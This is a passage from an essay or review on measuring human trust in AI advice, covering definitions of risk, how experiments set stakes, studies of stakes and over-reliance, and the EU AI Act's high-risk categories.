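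A defender of the definition can reply that actual risk and perceived risk are different things and need separate measures. To estimate the woman's actual risk, a researcher would look at how often the chatbot gives wrong answers about medicines and what those answers could do to someone with her condition. To find her perceived risk, the researcher would ask her. If her actual risk is high and her perceived risk is zero, she is in danger and doesn't know it. That is consistent with the definition, which implies only that her attitude isn't trust, because she is unaware of the risk.

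This reply is also consistent with criticising what she did. She accepted incorrect advice, so she over-relied on the chatbot whether or not she trusted it. She needs a warning so that she can decide whether to take the risk.

Separate measures would also show whether a warning had worked. The cards in Zhou and colleagues' experiment lowered trust, which could be good or bad. Someone who had seen no danger in asking about medicines might now judge the danger more or less accurately. Someone else might now be afraid to ask a chatbot what her doctor's abbreviations mean, though it can usually explain them correctly. Both would report less trust. Only comparing the risk each person perceived with the actual risk of the task could show that the warning had helped the first and misled the second.

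Stuck and colleagues write that trust is needed only when risk "exists or is perceived to exist", which would include the case of the woman with the tablets. This fits the reply, because needing trust is different from having it. A mistake could harm her, so she needs to consider whether to trust the chatbot, but she can't do so until she sees the risk.

A harder version of the objection is that she may see no danger because she trusts the chatbot. People who trust an old friend rarely think about how he might betray them, and it would be strange to say they trust him less than someone who worries about it. If trust makes people stop noticing risk, then requiring them to notice it in order to count as trusting would exclude some of the most trusting people.

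One solution requires only that the person would recognise the risk if someone asked her. Most people would probably agree that a chatbot could be wrong about medicines, even if they hadn't been thinking about it. On this version, the woman trusts the chatbot if she would say "I suppose it could be wrong", but not if she would say that computers never make mistakes. But Luhmann's Sunday walker would also pass this test, so this version counts much of what Luhmann called confidence as trust. Asking the question may also make people notice a danger they had been ignoring, so researchers should record people's behaviour before asking it.

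## What participants in trust experiments have at stake

Experimenters decide what their participants can win or lose, so it should be possible to count how many published studies of trust in AI involved a risk. One group of reviewers found that fewer than a third of experiments gave participants something real to lose, while another found that more than three-quarters included an element of risk. The figures differ mostly because the two groups counted different things as risk.

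### What the reviewers counted

Vereschak, Bailly and Caramiaux (2021), in *How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, surveyed 83 papers published between 2005 and the start of 2021. Only 22 defined trust, using 11 definitions between them, 3 of which mention vulnerability. Counting definitions slightly exaggerates the neglect of vulnerability, because one of the three is Lee and See's, which 10 of the 22 papers adopted. The 61 papers with no definition are a bigger problem, since a reader can't tell whether the researchers thought participants needed something to lose.

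Of the 65 quantitative studies, 20 (31 percent) used real incentives, such as money, and 48 (74 percent) used virtual incentives, such as game points or a simulated car crash. Some used both. Twelve studies had no element of vulnerability, and Vereschak and colleagues warn that such studies may be measuring confidence instead of trust.

*A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) reports the higher figure, finding an element of risk in 78.3 percent of 46 user studies. Vereschak also co-wrote this review, so the two groups probably largely agree about why risk matters.

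The rule for counting studies that involve risk comes from Miller's *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (2022). Under this rule, a study involves risk if participants suffer some downside when they trust a bad system or distrust a good one, and if they know this while deciding. The downside doesn't have to matter outside the experiment, so lost points count. Points were used in 45.7 percent of the studies, and 21.7 percent paid bonuses for good performance. In the only physically risky task, participants took apart traction batteries, the kind that power electric vehicles, for recycling.

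If we count only pay and physical danger as stakes, 11 of the 46 studies remain, or about 24 percent. Under the broader rule, 53 of the 65 quantitative studies in the earlier survey had real or virtual stakes, assuming the 12 studies without vulnerability were all quantitative.

| | Real stakes only | Real or virtual stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Vereschak and colleagues | 31% | About 82% |
| Mehrotra and colleagues | 24% | 78% |

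The two sets of experiments look much alike when counted in the same way. The match is only approximate, because the reviewers seem to treat some simulations differently. Vereschak and colleagues count a virtual car accident as a stake. Mehrotra and colleagues are stricter. They write that it is hard to argue that participants demonstrated trust at all when experimenters simply assume that people will take a simulated drive seriously because real driving is dangerous.

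More recent reviews suggest that the problem has continued. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026), in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, define high-stakes decisions as those where a mistake may cause material, financial or health-related harm. They searched for studies of AI advice that involved risk, uncertainty or conflicting information, and chose six. In several, the experimenters described the decision as risky but attached no material consequences to it. Fike and colleagues also found that the studies used "high-risk" inconsistently. Six studies are too few for a meaningful percentage, but the search terms included "risk" and "high stakes", so these studies should have been more likely than most to include material consequences.

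Raees and Papangelis add that half of the 22 studies in their review acknowledge a mismatch between the task and the participants' expertise or stakes, but they did not record how experimenters paid participants. Most of the participants were novices, but a novice may still care a good deal about a $5 bonus for judging loans correctly, and an experienced loan officer may not care at all about a simulated loan.

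### Ways of giving participants something to lose

The most common real incentive is a bonus for good performance. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviews 97 studies in which crowd workers, people who do small paid tasks online, made decisions with AI. Of these, 52 mention a bonus and 8 don't mention incentives at all. Some of the 52 gave workers no stake in the AI's advice, because they paid the bonus for something else, such as 25 cents for completing a survey.

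Bonuses also differ in what they put at risk. One study paid $5 to anyone who got more than 65 percent of the answers right. The next answer may put the whole $5 at risk for a worker right at that mark, but it puts nothing at risk for a worker who is already certain to pass or miss it. Another study chose one question at random and paid $1 if the worker had answered it correctly, so every answer carried the same small risk. A third paid 50 cents for a forecast of a student's ranking that was off by no more than five percentiles, and 10 cents less for each additional five percentiles of error. Workers therefore lost more for a bad mistake than for a slight one, as people usually do outside experiments.

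Miller argues that even small sums change what people do. He cites one experiment in which bonuses increased output on both a creative and a simple task, and another in which stakes of $1 affected people's decisions in online economic games. This is reasonable evidence that participants care about small bonuses, and on Jacovi and Miller's account the loss only has to be undesirable. But the sums can be very small. In a trip-planning experiment that two of the *Incentive-Tuning* reviewers had helped to run, participants received £8 an hour plus 20 pence for each correct answer. They earned £8.44 an hour on average, so the average participant would have lost about 44 pence an hour by getting everything wrong.

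A penalty takes away money that the participant already has or expects to keep. One study paid 5 cents for a correct prediction and deducted 2 cents for an incorrect one. Vereschak and colleagues found 12 studies that used money; 8 offered only bonuses, and 4 combined bonuses with penalties. Prospect theory, a psychological account of how people make risky choices, holds that losses affect people more than gains of the same size. If so, a 2-cent deduction should feel worse than a missed 2-cent bonus. Kaur and colleagues say researchers still need to study how well penalties work in these experiments.

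In a bet, the participant decides how much to risk. Economists use one such bet, the investment game, to study trust between people. They give players real money to invest, and what each player earns depends on what the others do. An experimenter could adapt this to AI by giving a participant $2 and letting her stake any part of it on the AI being right. This would come close to Luhmann's idea of trust, because she would be taking a risk she could have avoided. But the amount she staked would also depend on her taste for gambling, so a cautious person might stake very little on an AI she trusts.

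Experimenters can also put participants' time or effort at stake. In three of the studies that Vereschak and colleagues reviewed, participants had to wait a few seconds after every wrong decision, which quickly becomes annoying. Two others relied on wasted effort, such as working on a puzzle for a long time and then losing. A delay costs the experimenter almost nothing and is a real loss for crowd workers paid by the task, but participants paid by the hour may welcome the break.

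Virtual penalties are usually lost game points, and the other virtual stakes are imagined harm. In 29 of the quantitative studies, something bad could happen to the participant within the simulation, such as a car accident. In 9, it could happen to someone else, such as a virtual teammate who might be injured or killed. The more absorbed participants are in the story, the more they have at stake. Vereschak and colleagues cite research suggesting that people make more realistic decisions about risk if a virtual environment is immersive enough. But participants also know that researchers aren't allowed to hurt them. In one simulated emergency evacuation, they rated the scenario's credibility at 1.5 out of 7. If the experimenters hadn't asked about credibility, they could easily have reported the study as a test of trust in a life-threatening situation.

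Experiments can make harm to another person real. Miller describes experiments in which some participants play decision subjects, such as borrowers, and their bonuses depend on what other participants decide, so a mistaken refusal costs the person playing the borrower money. Because these participants have no control over the decision, Miller says that any such bonus must come on top of their basic pay.

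He also mentions deception, which means making participants believe they are at risk when they aren't, and warns that it raises ethical concerns. In a mild case described by Kaur and colleagues, researchers told participants that at least the top half would get a $2 bonus for the thoroughness of their evaluations, then paid it to everyone. Participants had good reason to think they might miss the bonus, so they faced a risk by the perceptual definition, even though their actual expected loss was zero.

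### Whether lost points are enough

Miller argues that losing points is "a reasonable proxy for low stakes risk" and is enough to measure trust through reliance. If losing points doesn't count as risk, the share of studies in Mehrotra and colleagues' review that had an element of risk falls from 78 percent to about 33 percent, assuming that none of the studies with points also used another stake.

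His main evidence is a story about one of his own experiments, which awarded points to keep people interested. Some participants set up a leaderboard outside the laboratory. Once it had a handful of names, people began asking to repeat the experiment without pay so they could move up. He also cites a paper arguing that researchers can study how people interact with AI more realistically by using games than by using ordinary laboratory tasks.

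The people who asked to play again obviously cared about their scores. If they also disliked losing points, then following bad advice had an undesirable result for them, which is all that Jacovi and Miller's definition requires. But they may have cared because the leaderboard ranked them among people they knew, and a crowd worker who never sees anyone else's score has no such rank to lose. The experiments on small stakes that Miller cites don't show whether such a worker would care about losing points, because they used money, which people can spend afterwards.

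Participants can also be interested in a game without being vulnerable in it, just as many people enjoy a crossword without minding much if they get a clue wrong. Points may usefully make participants pay more attention but still leave them with nothing they would be sorry to lose.

Miller's claim therefore seems right for participants who care about their points and wrong for those who don't. An experimenter can find out whether her participants care by letting them take ten seconds to check the original documents before they accept the AI's advice. Half of them, chosen at random, would lose points for mistakes, and the others would do the same task without points. If the first group checks more often, they care about the points at least enough to give up some time for them. If both groups check equally often, it would be hard to argue that the points had put anyone at risk.

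Miller claims only that researchers shouldn't use results from games or small bonuses to conclude that a model is trustworthy for high-stakes decisions. Whether people behave differently when more is at stake is a separate question, and only 12 of the 97 studies in Kaur and colleagues' review discuss what effect their incentives may have had.

### How to choose an incentive

Kaur and colleagues found that researchers mostly set bonuses by rule of thumb and rarely explain the amount. They propose five steps. Researchers should first state what the incentive is for, such as fair pay or a sense of real stakes. They should then set the basic pay, design any bonus, ask participants for feedback, and consider how the scheme may have affected the results. Kaur and colleagues also provide a template for reporting the first three steps and recommend testing the payments in a small pilot study.

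Larger stakes don't always improve a trust experiment. Penalties may make people take a task more seriously, but excessive ones can discourage them from taking part. Larger bonuses don't always produce better work. Vereschak and colleagues warn that people may ignore a bonus that is too small, while one that is too large may harm their motivation by putting too much pressure on them.

A bonus can also reward the behaviour researchers want to measure. For the trip-planning experiment, Kaur and colleagues considered paying more for correct answers when the AI was wrong, to encourage participants to think for themselves. They decided against it because they wanted to measure how appropriately people rely on the AI without a bonus for doing so.

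Such a scheme can also make participants look as if they distrust the AI when they are only following the incentive. Suppose a task has two possible answers and the AI is right 80 percent of the time. A correct answer earns 20 pence when the AI is right and £1 when it is wrong. Someone who always follows the AI earns 16 pence per question on average, and someone who always rejects it earns 20 pence. A participant trying to earn the most would therefore reject every recommendation, even though the AI is usually right.

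Kaur and colleagues discuss a study of hate speech detection that paid a flat £9 an hour and deliberately didn't reward correct answers, because its purpose was to find out what users value. They also suggest a small bonus for participants who pass questions about the instructions. The bonus gives people a reason to read carefully, but it creates the wrong stake for research on trust, because participants lose nothing if the AI gives them bad advice.

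Kaur and colleagues' most useful suggestion for trust research is also their easiest step, asking participants about the decision afterwards. For the hate speech study, they recommend surveying participants on whether they understood the decision's consequences and stakes. A trust researcher could also ask more directly what participants thought they would lose by following a wrong recommendation. Kaur and colleagues haven't rerun either study with their changes, so it isn't yet clear how much difference the five steps would make.

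### Judging a fictional defendant

Suppose a crowd worker receives $2 to judge 20 fictional defendants. For each one, she reads a short description, sees an AI's prediction of whether he will commit another crime, and gives her own answer. The AI is wrong for 30 percent of the defendants.

If risk is a property of the kind of decision, her task is high-risk because it belongs to criminal justice. Raees and Papangelis use the label "critical domains" for medical diagnosis, drug prescription, and a study in which crowd workers judged the likelihood of reoffending. The label makes sense for a court considering buying the system, but it would be the same whether the worker received $200 or nothing.

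If risk is expected loss, its size depends on whose losses are counted. A court would count the time a harmless defendant spends in jail and the crimes a dangerous one commits after release. Neither can happen in the experiment. The worker also gets her $2 whatever she answers, so her own expected loss from following the AI is zero. If she instead earned 5 cents for each correct answer and lost 2 cents for each wrong one, a wrong answer would leave her 7 cents worse off than a right one. Since the AI is wrong 30% of the time, following it would then have an expected loss of 0.3 × 7, or 2.1 cents per defendant, which is 42 cents over 20 defendants.

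If risk is what a participant thinks she could lose, researchers can't infer it from the payment scheme alone. A participant paid a flat fee probably sees nothing to lose, but she might hate the thought of misjudging someone, even a fictional person. She might suspect that her answers will help train a system for real courts. Or she might worry that the researchers will refuse to pay her if she gets too many answers wrong, even though they have no such plan.

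| How the experimenters pay her | Risk by kind of decision | Her expected loss per defendant | Risk she is likely to perceive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat fee | High | None | Probably none |
| Flat fee, and she loses points for mistakes | High | No money | Depends on whether she cares about points |
| 5 cents if right, minus 2 cents if wrong | High | 2.1 cents | Small |
| Flat fee, but they falsely tell her that mistakes will reduce it | High | None | Possibly the whole $2 |

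Reviewers could classify the flat-fee version differently too. Vereschak and colleagues might treat harm to the fictional defendant as a virtual consequence for someone else. Mehrotra and colleagues include one study of criminal justice predictions among those that relied on the task's real-world risk, which they consider a poor basis for claiming to study trust.

If the worker then rates her trust in the AI at 6 out of 7, the first row of the table gives little reason to think that a judge would give the same rating. The experiment also doesn't test whether the worker would rely on the system if she had something to lose. Researchers could make such results much easier to interpret by stating what a participant lost each time she followed a wrong recommendation, and whether she knew it. They could report in one line that she lost seven cents each time and was told so, and readers could then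 apply whichever definition of risk they prefer.

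## What changes when the stakes are raised

Suppose a bank starts taking $380 from a loan officer's pay whenever an applicant she approved defaults. She might check the AI system's recommendations more carefully, because following a bad one now costs her money. Or she might follow them more often, because she is afraid of making a mistake of her own. Experimenters who raise the stakes have seen both responses.

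The risk condition is only the claim that trust requires some risk, so it predicts neither. Still, if people treat the same advice differently when they have something at stake, experiments without stakes are a poor guide to how they will behave at work.

### Payment for each answer

Paying more for correct answers can make people less likely to accept wrong advice. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023), 114 people tried to find the exits of difficult mazes with a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Each person earned 1 cent per correct maze in one half of the experiment and 50 cents in the other. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions at 50 cents, with an estimated difference of 0.93 (95 percent credible interval 0.41 to 1.46). If these figures are in log-odds, as their size suggests, the odds of accepting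 a wrong suggestion were about two and a half times as high at 1 cent as at 50 cents.

Half of the participants also saw the AI's proposed path drawn on the maze, so they could notice if it went through a wall. Making the advice easier to check in this way reduced over-reliance more than paying fifty times as much did (a difference of 2.47, compared with 0.93).

Vasconcelos and colleagues explain both results by how people weigh effort against benefit. Following the AI takes no effort, while checking it takes some but avoids mistakes. Higher pay makes avoiding a mistake more valuable, and a visible path makes checking easier. Both effects can occur without any change in how much people trust the AI.

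People who accept fewer wrong suggestions may also be rejecting more correct ones, so the change isn't always an improvement. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which making people think harder before they used an AI's advice led them to follow less of its incorrect advice but also less of its correct advice. A loan officer who ignores every recommendation to approve will never approve a bad loan on the AI's advice, but she'll also turn away a lot of good customers.

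Penalties for wrong answers also reduce reliance. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked participants six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online, so that the AI's answers would nearly always be wrong. In three of the experiments, with 2,508 people in total, some participants gained 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each incorrect one, while "I don't know" cost nothing.

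| | AI advice, no stakes | AI advice, 10 cents at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes explained once: requests for advice, out of 6 | 5.44 | 4.93 |
| Stakes explained once: correct answers | 10% | 17% |
| Reminder before each question: requests for advice, out of 6 | 5.27 | 4.53 |
| Reminder before each question: correct answers | 11% | 16% |
| Reminder, and advice shown automatically: correct answers | 7% | 14% |

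The participants in the last row couldn't avoid seeing the advice. They still did better with money at stake, so the stakes must have affected how they used the advice and not only whether they asked for it.

Even so, most participants relied on the AI far too much. When they had money at stake, a reminder before each question and the option to ask the AI, they said "I don't know" only 8 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for participants with the same stakes but no AI. Those with the AI were right about 16 percent of the time. Since a right answer earned 10 cents and a wrong one lost 10 cents, they lost about 6 cents per question on average. They could have avoided this loss by declining every question. Marcoccia and colleagues also describe experiments by Shaw and Nave in which people who consulted a faulty AI became less accurate but more confident, and incentives did not eliminate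 the pattern.

Because the advice was almost always wrong, these experiments can't show whether higher stakes help people distinguish good advice from bad. A participant who became suspicious of everything the AI suggested would have looked just as discerning as one who had learned to spot its mistakes.

### Threatened losses

In *Raising the Stakes* (Haduong and Smith, 2024), crowd workers judged whether each of 16 hotel reviews was genuine or fake, saw an AI's prediction, and then gave a final answer. The researchers chose reviews so that the AI would be wrong about half of them. Forty workers received a fixed payment. The other 45 worked for a bonus that shrank with each mistake, by 80 cents from a possible $2 in one half of the task and by 10 cents from a possible $1 in the other.

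Haduong and Smith conclude that people use AI advice more appropriately when the stakes are high. Workers who stood to lose 80 cents were more likely than those on fixed pay to switch to the AI's answer when it was right (p = 0.008), and about as likely to ignore it when it was wrong. But the difference in switching was tiny, with a rank-biserial correlation of 0.023 on a scale from −1 to 1. If we picked one result at random from each group, the high-stakes one would be better only 2.3 percentage points more often than it would be worse.

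Such a small difference would be unlikely to be significant among 85 people, so the test probably treated each judgment as a separate observation. That would overstate the certainty, because each person made 16 judgments. Accuracy also barely changed, at 48 percent both with fixed pay and in the high-stakes half, about what people would get by guessing.

The smaller penalty, 10 cents per mistake, seems to have made workers worse at ignoring wrong advice than those on fixed pay (p = 0.013), though the difference was again very small. Haduong and Smith suggest that these workers were less careful because they would keep part of the bonus even if they got everything wrong. Eight mistakes would have cost them 80 cents of their $1 bonus.

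In the high-stakes half, three mistakes cost a worker the whole $2. Someone who is right half the time will typically make her third mistake by about the sixth review, which leaves her nothing to lose on the last two. But nobody told workers which answers were wrong, so she wouldn't have known that. The researchers also paid everyone a full $5 bonus in the end.

Haduong and Smith repeated the experiment with 76 other workers and highlighted the words that had influenced the AI's prediction. The small benefit of high stakes was no longer significant for accepting correct advice, and in the low-stakes half, workers with money at stake were again worse than those on fixed pay at rejecting incorrect advice. The highlighted words included "is", which is little help in judging whether a review is fake. These workers had nothing to check the highlighted words against, whereas participants solving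 mazes could check a path against the walls.

Higher stakes made over-reliance worse in an experiment reported in *Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2026), a different paper with the same main title. Participants looked at X-rays of invented creatures made of blocks and decided whether each had a bone disease, first alone and later with an AI that was correct on 28 of the 40 X-rays. Johnson analysed data from 52 people. The 24 in the low-stakes group read that the disease was mild and that they could lose a £1.50 bonus if their accuracy fell below 75 percent. The 28 in the high-stakes group read that the disease was life-threatening and that they could lose a £4.50 bonus if their accuracy fell below 90 percent. Everyone actually received £4.50.

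Johnson expected the raised-stakes group to be more accurate, follow less of the AI's wrong advice, take longer and trust the AI less. Only the prediction about time was right. When using the AI, the raised-stakes group took longer over each diagnosis (d = 0.44, a small to medium difference), but they followed more of its wrong advice (r = 0.27) and were no more accurate. Their median trust rating was 3.38, the same as in the low-stakes group.

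The payment rules make this result more surprising. Someone who always followed the AI would be right 70 percent of the time. In the low-stakes group, they would earn part of the bonus, because the bonus shrank gradually as accuracy fell to 60 percent. In the raised-stakes group, they would earn no bonus, because it ran out at 75 percent. The raised-stakes group therefore had more reason to think for themselves, although they didn't know how accurate the AI was.

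In Johnson's study, when a participant's own diagnosis had been right and the AI's was wrong, taking longer helped only if the stakes were low. In the low-stakes group, taking one standard deviation longer roughly tripled the odds that the participant would stick with the right answer (an odds ratio of 3.09). Raising the stakes multiplied this ratio by 0.32, bringing it to almost exactly 1. Johnson writes that participants deferred more to wrong advice the longer they took, but judging by these figures, the extra time seems only to have stopped helping.

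The experiment was small and changed the money and the story together, so we can't tell which mattered. Both groups also gave the task a median importance of 5 out of 5, so the low-stakes group may have taken a mild disease in an imaginary creature almost as seriously as the high-stakes group took a fatal one.

### Stakes in a story

In other experiments, participants read about serious consequences but risk nothing themselves. For *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026), Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha had 285 American adults each read about four people facing financial decisions and rate the advice those people received. The low-stakes decisions included whether to buy travel insurance, and the high-stakes ones included whether to leave work for graduate school. Participants earned $3 regardless of how they rated the advice.

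Participants rated the advice in high-stakes stories as more likely to mislead someone or cause financial harm, by 0.44 standard deviations. They also said that in the person's situation they would trust it slightly less (by 0.11) and be less comfortable following it (by 0.16). The difference in trust disappeared once Kapadia and colleagues accounted for participants' ratings of the advice's quality, clarity and safety, and of how knowledgeable its source was. This fits with the idea that high stakes lower trust by making people more worried about the advice, but participants gave all these ratings together, so it is uncertain whether the worry came first.

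Kapadia and colleagues also tested whether stakes changed how strongly trust and the other ratings predicted willingness to follow the advice, and found no good evidence that they did. They then tested whether stakes changed how the other ratings predicted trust. That result was less clear (p = 0.10 after correction for multiple tests), so a small effect is possible.

The drop in trust may have little to do with AI. Only some of the advice was written in the style of an AI system, and the rest was written like advice from a financial planner or an online forum. The stories also differed in more than their stakes, since choosing a graduate school is a different kind of decision from buying travel insurance.

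Stakes might affect trust in AI more than trust in people. Fahnenstich, Rieger and Roesler (2024) compared human and AI advisers in *Trusting under risk*. According to Fike and colleagues, trust in the AI fell relative to trust in the human when the risk was high, but risk affected the trust people reported more than how much they relied on the advisers. If stakes do affect trust in AI more, the average across all the advice in the financial study could understate the drop for AI advice.

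High stakes might also change what people look for in an adviser without changing their average trust. *How Supportive and Precise AI Communication Styles Influence Adherence to AI Advice* (Su, 2026) discusses how risk alters people's sensitivity to an adviser's style. Precise language signals ability and supportive language signals benevolence, two of the qualities that create trust in Mayer and colleagues' model. Someone choosing a film might be happy with a friendly chatbot that is vague about its reasons, but want exact figures from the same chatbot when choosing a mortgage.

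### What a difference in definition can explain

The experiments created risk in different ways, and most of them did not measure trust.

| | What was at stake | People | Following wrong advice | Reported trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vasconcelos and colleagues | 50 cents per maze instead of 1 cent | 114 | Fell | Not studied |
| Marcoccia and colleagues | 10 cents gained or lost per answer | 2,508 | Fell | Not studied |
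| Haduong and Smith | A threatened loss of 80 cents per mistake | 85 | No clear change | Not studied |
| Johnson | A larger threatened loss and a more frightening story | 52 | Rose | No difference |
| Kapadia and colleagues | Larger decisions by people in stories | 285 | Not observed | Fell slightly |

The researchers disagree partly because they raised the stakes for different people. Kapadia and colleagues raised them for people in stories, so participants considered a high-risk kind of decision but had no expected loss of their own. They found that trust falls slightly, while Johnson found that it stays the same. These findings don't contradict each other, because Kapadia's participants were asked to imagine how they would feel, while Johnson's believed that their own money was at stake.

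Labeling stakes by the type of decision can't explain the results with money, because solving a maze would be labeled low-stakes whether it pays 1 cent or 50.

Actual expected loss could explain the results only if many participants guessed when their pay wasn't really at risk. Raising the stakes clearly made following wrong advice less common in the two sets of experiments where payment really depended on the answers, but not in the two where the researchers secretly paid everyone in full. Participants couldn't see this difference, and someone who believes she'll lose 80 cents has as much reason to be careful as someone who really will.

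No definition of risk explains why over-reliance fell in the maze experiment but rose in the X-ray experiment. Both groups had reason to think that accuracy would affect their pay, so both faced a risk in the perceptual sense. One likely reason is that anyone can check a path through a maze by following it, while participants could study an X-ray for a long time and still be unsure. The X-ray result could also be due to chance, since it comes from 52 people.

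### Effort or trust

The simplest explanation for the maze result is that people who earn 50 cents for a correct maze try harder to solve it, so they notice more of the AI's mistakes. They rely on the AI less, but their opinion of it may be the same as before.

Other experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues support this explanation. In one version of the maze task, the AI's path turned blue as soon as it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion. In another experiment, participants chose between an easier task and a harder one that paid more. They were willing to give up about 19 more credits out of 100 for a path drawn on the maze than for one written as a list of directions. People will give up some pay to avoid effort, and they rarely accept advice they can easily see is wrong.

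Effort explains only part of the X-ray results. The raised-stakes group took longer, and if the extra time didn't help them find the AI's mistakes, that would explain why they were no more accurate. But it wouldn't explain why they followed more wrong advice than the low-stakes group. Johnson suggests that participants who couldn't confirm their own judgments deferred to the AI under pressure, perhaps because that let them share the responsibility.

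The two meanings of "perceived risk" in models of trust help explain these results. Mayer and colleagues mean the risk of relying on the AI, so more of it should make people rely on the AI less, as they did in the mazes. For Wisniewski and colleagues, it is the risk of managing without the AI, which should make people rely on it more, as they did with the X-rays. Higher stakes make both the AI's mistakes and people's own more serious, so the effect on reliance may depend on which mistakes people fear more.

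This would also explain how the same penalty could affect two loan officers differently. An officer with twenty years of experience might respond to a $380 deduction by reading the files herself. A new officer might decide the AI is less likely to be wrong than she is and approve whatever it recommends. A researcher who averaged their decisions might conclude the penalty had no effect.

Answers to the film questions also suggest that higher stakes make people more cautious whether or not they have an AI's advice. When Marcoccia and colleagues reminded participants of the stakes before each question, "I don't know" answers rose by about 9 percentage points among people without the AI and by about 6 among people with it. The difference between these increases could easily be due to chance. Trust in the AI can't explain the added caution of people who didn't have it, and may not explain much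 of the other group's either.

Accuracy followed a different pattern in the same experiment. Stakes raised it among people with the AI but not among people without it, who were right 28 percent of the time with no stakes and 27 percent with them. Effort may still explain this. Trying harder should help people without the AI too, but they may already have been trying as hard as they could to remember the film. People with the AI may have let it replace some of that effort until they had money to lose.

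We need measurements of trust to choose between these explanations, and among the experiments with money at stake, only Johnson reports any. He found no difference, which favours effort or fear of one's own mistakes over a change in trust as the explanation. But with 52 participants, he could easily have missed a modest difference.

A better experiment would measure the same people's trust before and after raising the stakes. It would include correct and incorrect advice, some of it impossible to check. If people relied less on the AI only where they could check its advice, and their trust ratings stayed the same, the best explanation would be that they put more effort into checking. If they also relied on it less where checking was impossible, effort could not be the whole explanation. The ratings would then show whether they trusted the AI less or were less willing to act on the same level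 of trust.

The same experiment could also test Mayer and colleagues' view that trust can exist before risk does. The maze experiment came close to this design, because the same people worked for both 1 cent and 50 cents, but Vasconcelos and colleagues chose not to study trust.

### Larger stakes at work

The four research teams that used money offered at most a few dollars, and none of them studied professionals at work. A loan officer who could lose $380 might be far more careful than a crowd worker who could lose 80 cents. She might also do worse, because people sometimes "choke" under pressure, meaning that anxiety harms their performance. Haduong and Smith saw no sign of this, but their stakes were probably too small to make anyone very anxious.

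Evidence from medicine suggests that serious consequences aren't enough to make people reason well. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite surveys that put the rate of diagnostic error at around 10 to 15 percent, with about three-quarters of the errors due to faulty thinking. These figures concern doctors' own judgments, not their use of AI advice.

The closest evidence about professionals and AI comes from Gazit and colleagues, who surveyed business managers about choosing between human and algorithmic advisers. As Haduong and Smith describe it, the pressure of responsibility overrode the managers' logical reasoning and led them to rely on AI less appropriately. The managers had real responsibilities, but the survey recorded only what they said they would do. A bank could learn more by introducing the $380 deduction in a random half of its branches and comparing how often officers in the two groups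 follow the AI when it turns out to be right and when it turns out to be wrong. It would also have to record what the officers would have decided without the AI.

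## Which decisions the law counts as high-risk

When a bank uses an AI system to advise its loan officers, the laws that apply to those decisions in the European Union (EU) depend mostly on whether the system belongs to a legal category called high-risk. This classification doesn't depend on the system's error rate or on what the loan officer stands to lose. Lawmakers created the category to protect applicants and other decision subjects, so they had little reason to consider the officer's own risk.

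### A definition and a list

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, defines risk and lists high-risk uses. Article 3 defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. This is close to expected loss, although the Act doesn't require multiplying the two.

A company can usually classify its system without estimating the probability or severity of harm. Under *Article 6* of the EU AI Act, a system is high-risk if it is a product such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, and existing law requires an outside body to check the product before sale. A system can also be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III, which names specific uses in eight areas, including education, employment, law enforcement and essential services. The listed uses include evaluating a person's creditworthiness and filtering job applications.

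The European Commission, the EU's executive, treats the list as exhaustive in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). Some listed systems can qualify for an exemption, but beyond the conditions for that exemption, nobody separately assesses whether a system poses a significant risk. A credit model that is wrong about one applicant in a thousand is therefore in the same category as one that is wrong about one in five.

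Probability and severity matter more when the Commission changes the list. It can add a use only if the risk is at least as great as that of the uses already there. Under the Act, it must also consider whether people can opt out of the AI's decision, how much less power they have than the organisation using the AI, and how easily the outcome can be reversed. These criteria resemble susceptibility, which Zanotti and colleagues separate from hazard, but the Commission applies them to a whole kind of use rather than to a particular applicant.

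The limits of a listed use can be surprising. The Commission's draft covers AI that helps decide on mortgages and ordinary consumer credit, but not loans for leisure or travel, because the Commission doesn't consider those essential. Suppose a self-employed man needs $10,000 to repair the van he works from, and could lose his livelihood if he is refused. If he borrows in his own name and the AI evaluates his personal finances, the system is high-risk. If his company borrows the money and the bank checks his creditworthiness because he is backing the loan, that check falls outside the list.

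### Influence and profiling

A company that develops or sells an AI system, which the Act calls a provider, can exempt a listed system that doesn't materially influence decisions. It has to show that the system meets one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as detecting duplicate documents.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it.
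- It does preparatory work for an assessment, such as indexing files.

For example, the European Commission would exempt software that converts job applications into a common format, but not software that scores applicants for suitability. It would also exempt a system that summarises medical reports for an official who decides on healthcare benefits, because the official must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding.

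The exemption doesn't apply to listed systems that profile people, so these are always high-risk. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their finances, health or performance at work. Credit scoring does this, so a credit-scoring system is high-risk even if loan officers barely look at the score.

Few of the AI-assisted decisions discussed so far could be exempt under these rules. Under the Commission's draft, a system can't count as preparatory if its provider intends it to produce a specific recommendation or evaluation of a case. A high-risk system also stays high-risk when a person makes the final choice, because the Commission treats human oversight as one of the duties that come with such a system.

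The exemption for summaries seems less secure than the Commission suggests. It depends on the official reading the reports, but many participants in the film experiment followed bad advice even when money was at stake. An official with forty cases to finish might read only the summaries. A summary that leaves out a diagnosis could then decide a case, even though the provider correctly described the system's intended use.

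Providers also assess their own systems. A provider that claims the exemption must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. Authorities can disagree, require changes and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules. This is a reasonable check, but the provider has an interest in concluding that its system has little influence on decisions.

### Draft guidance and later deadlines

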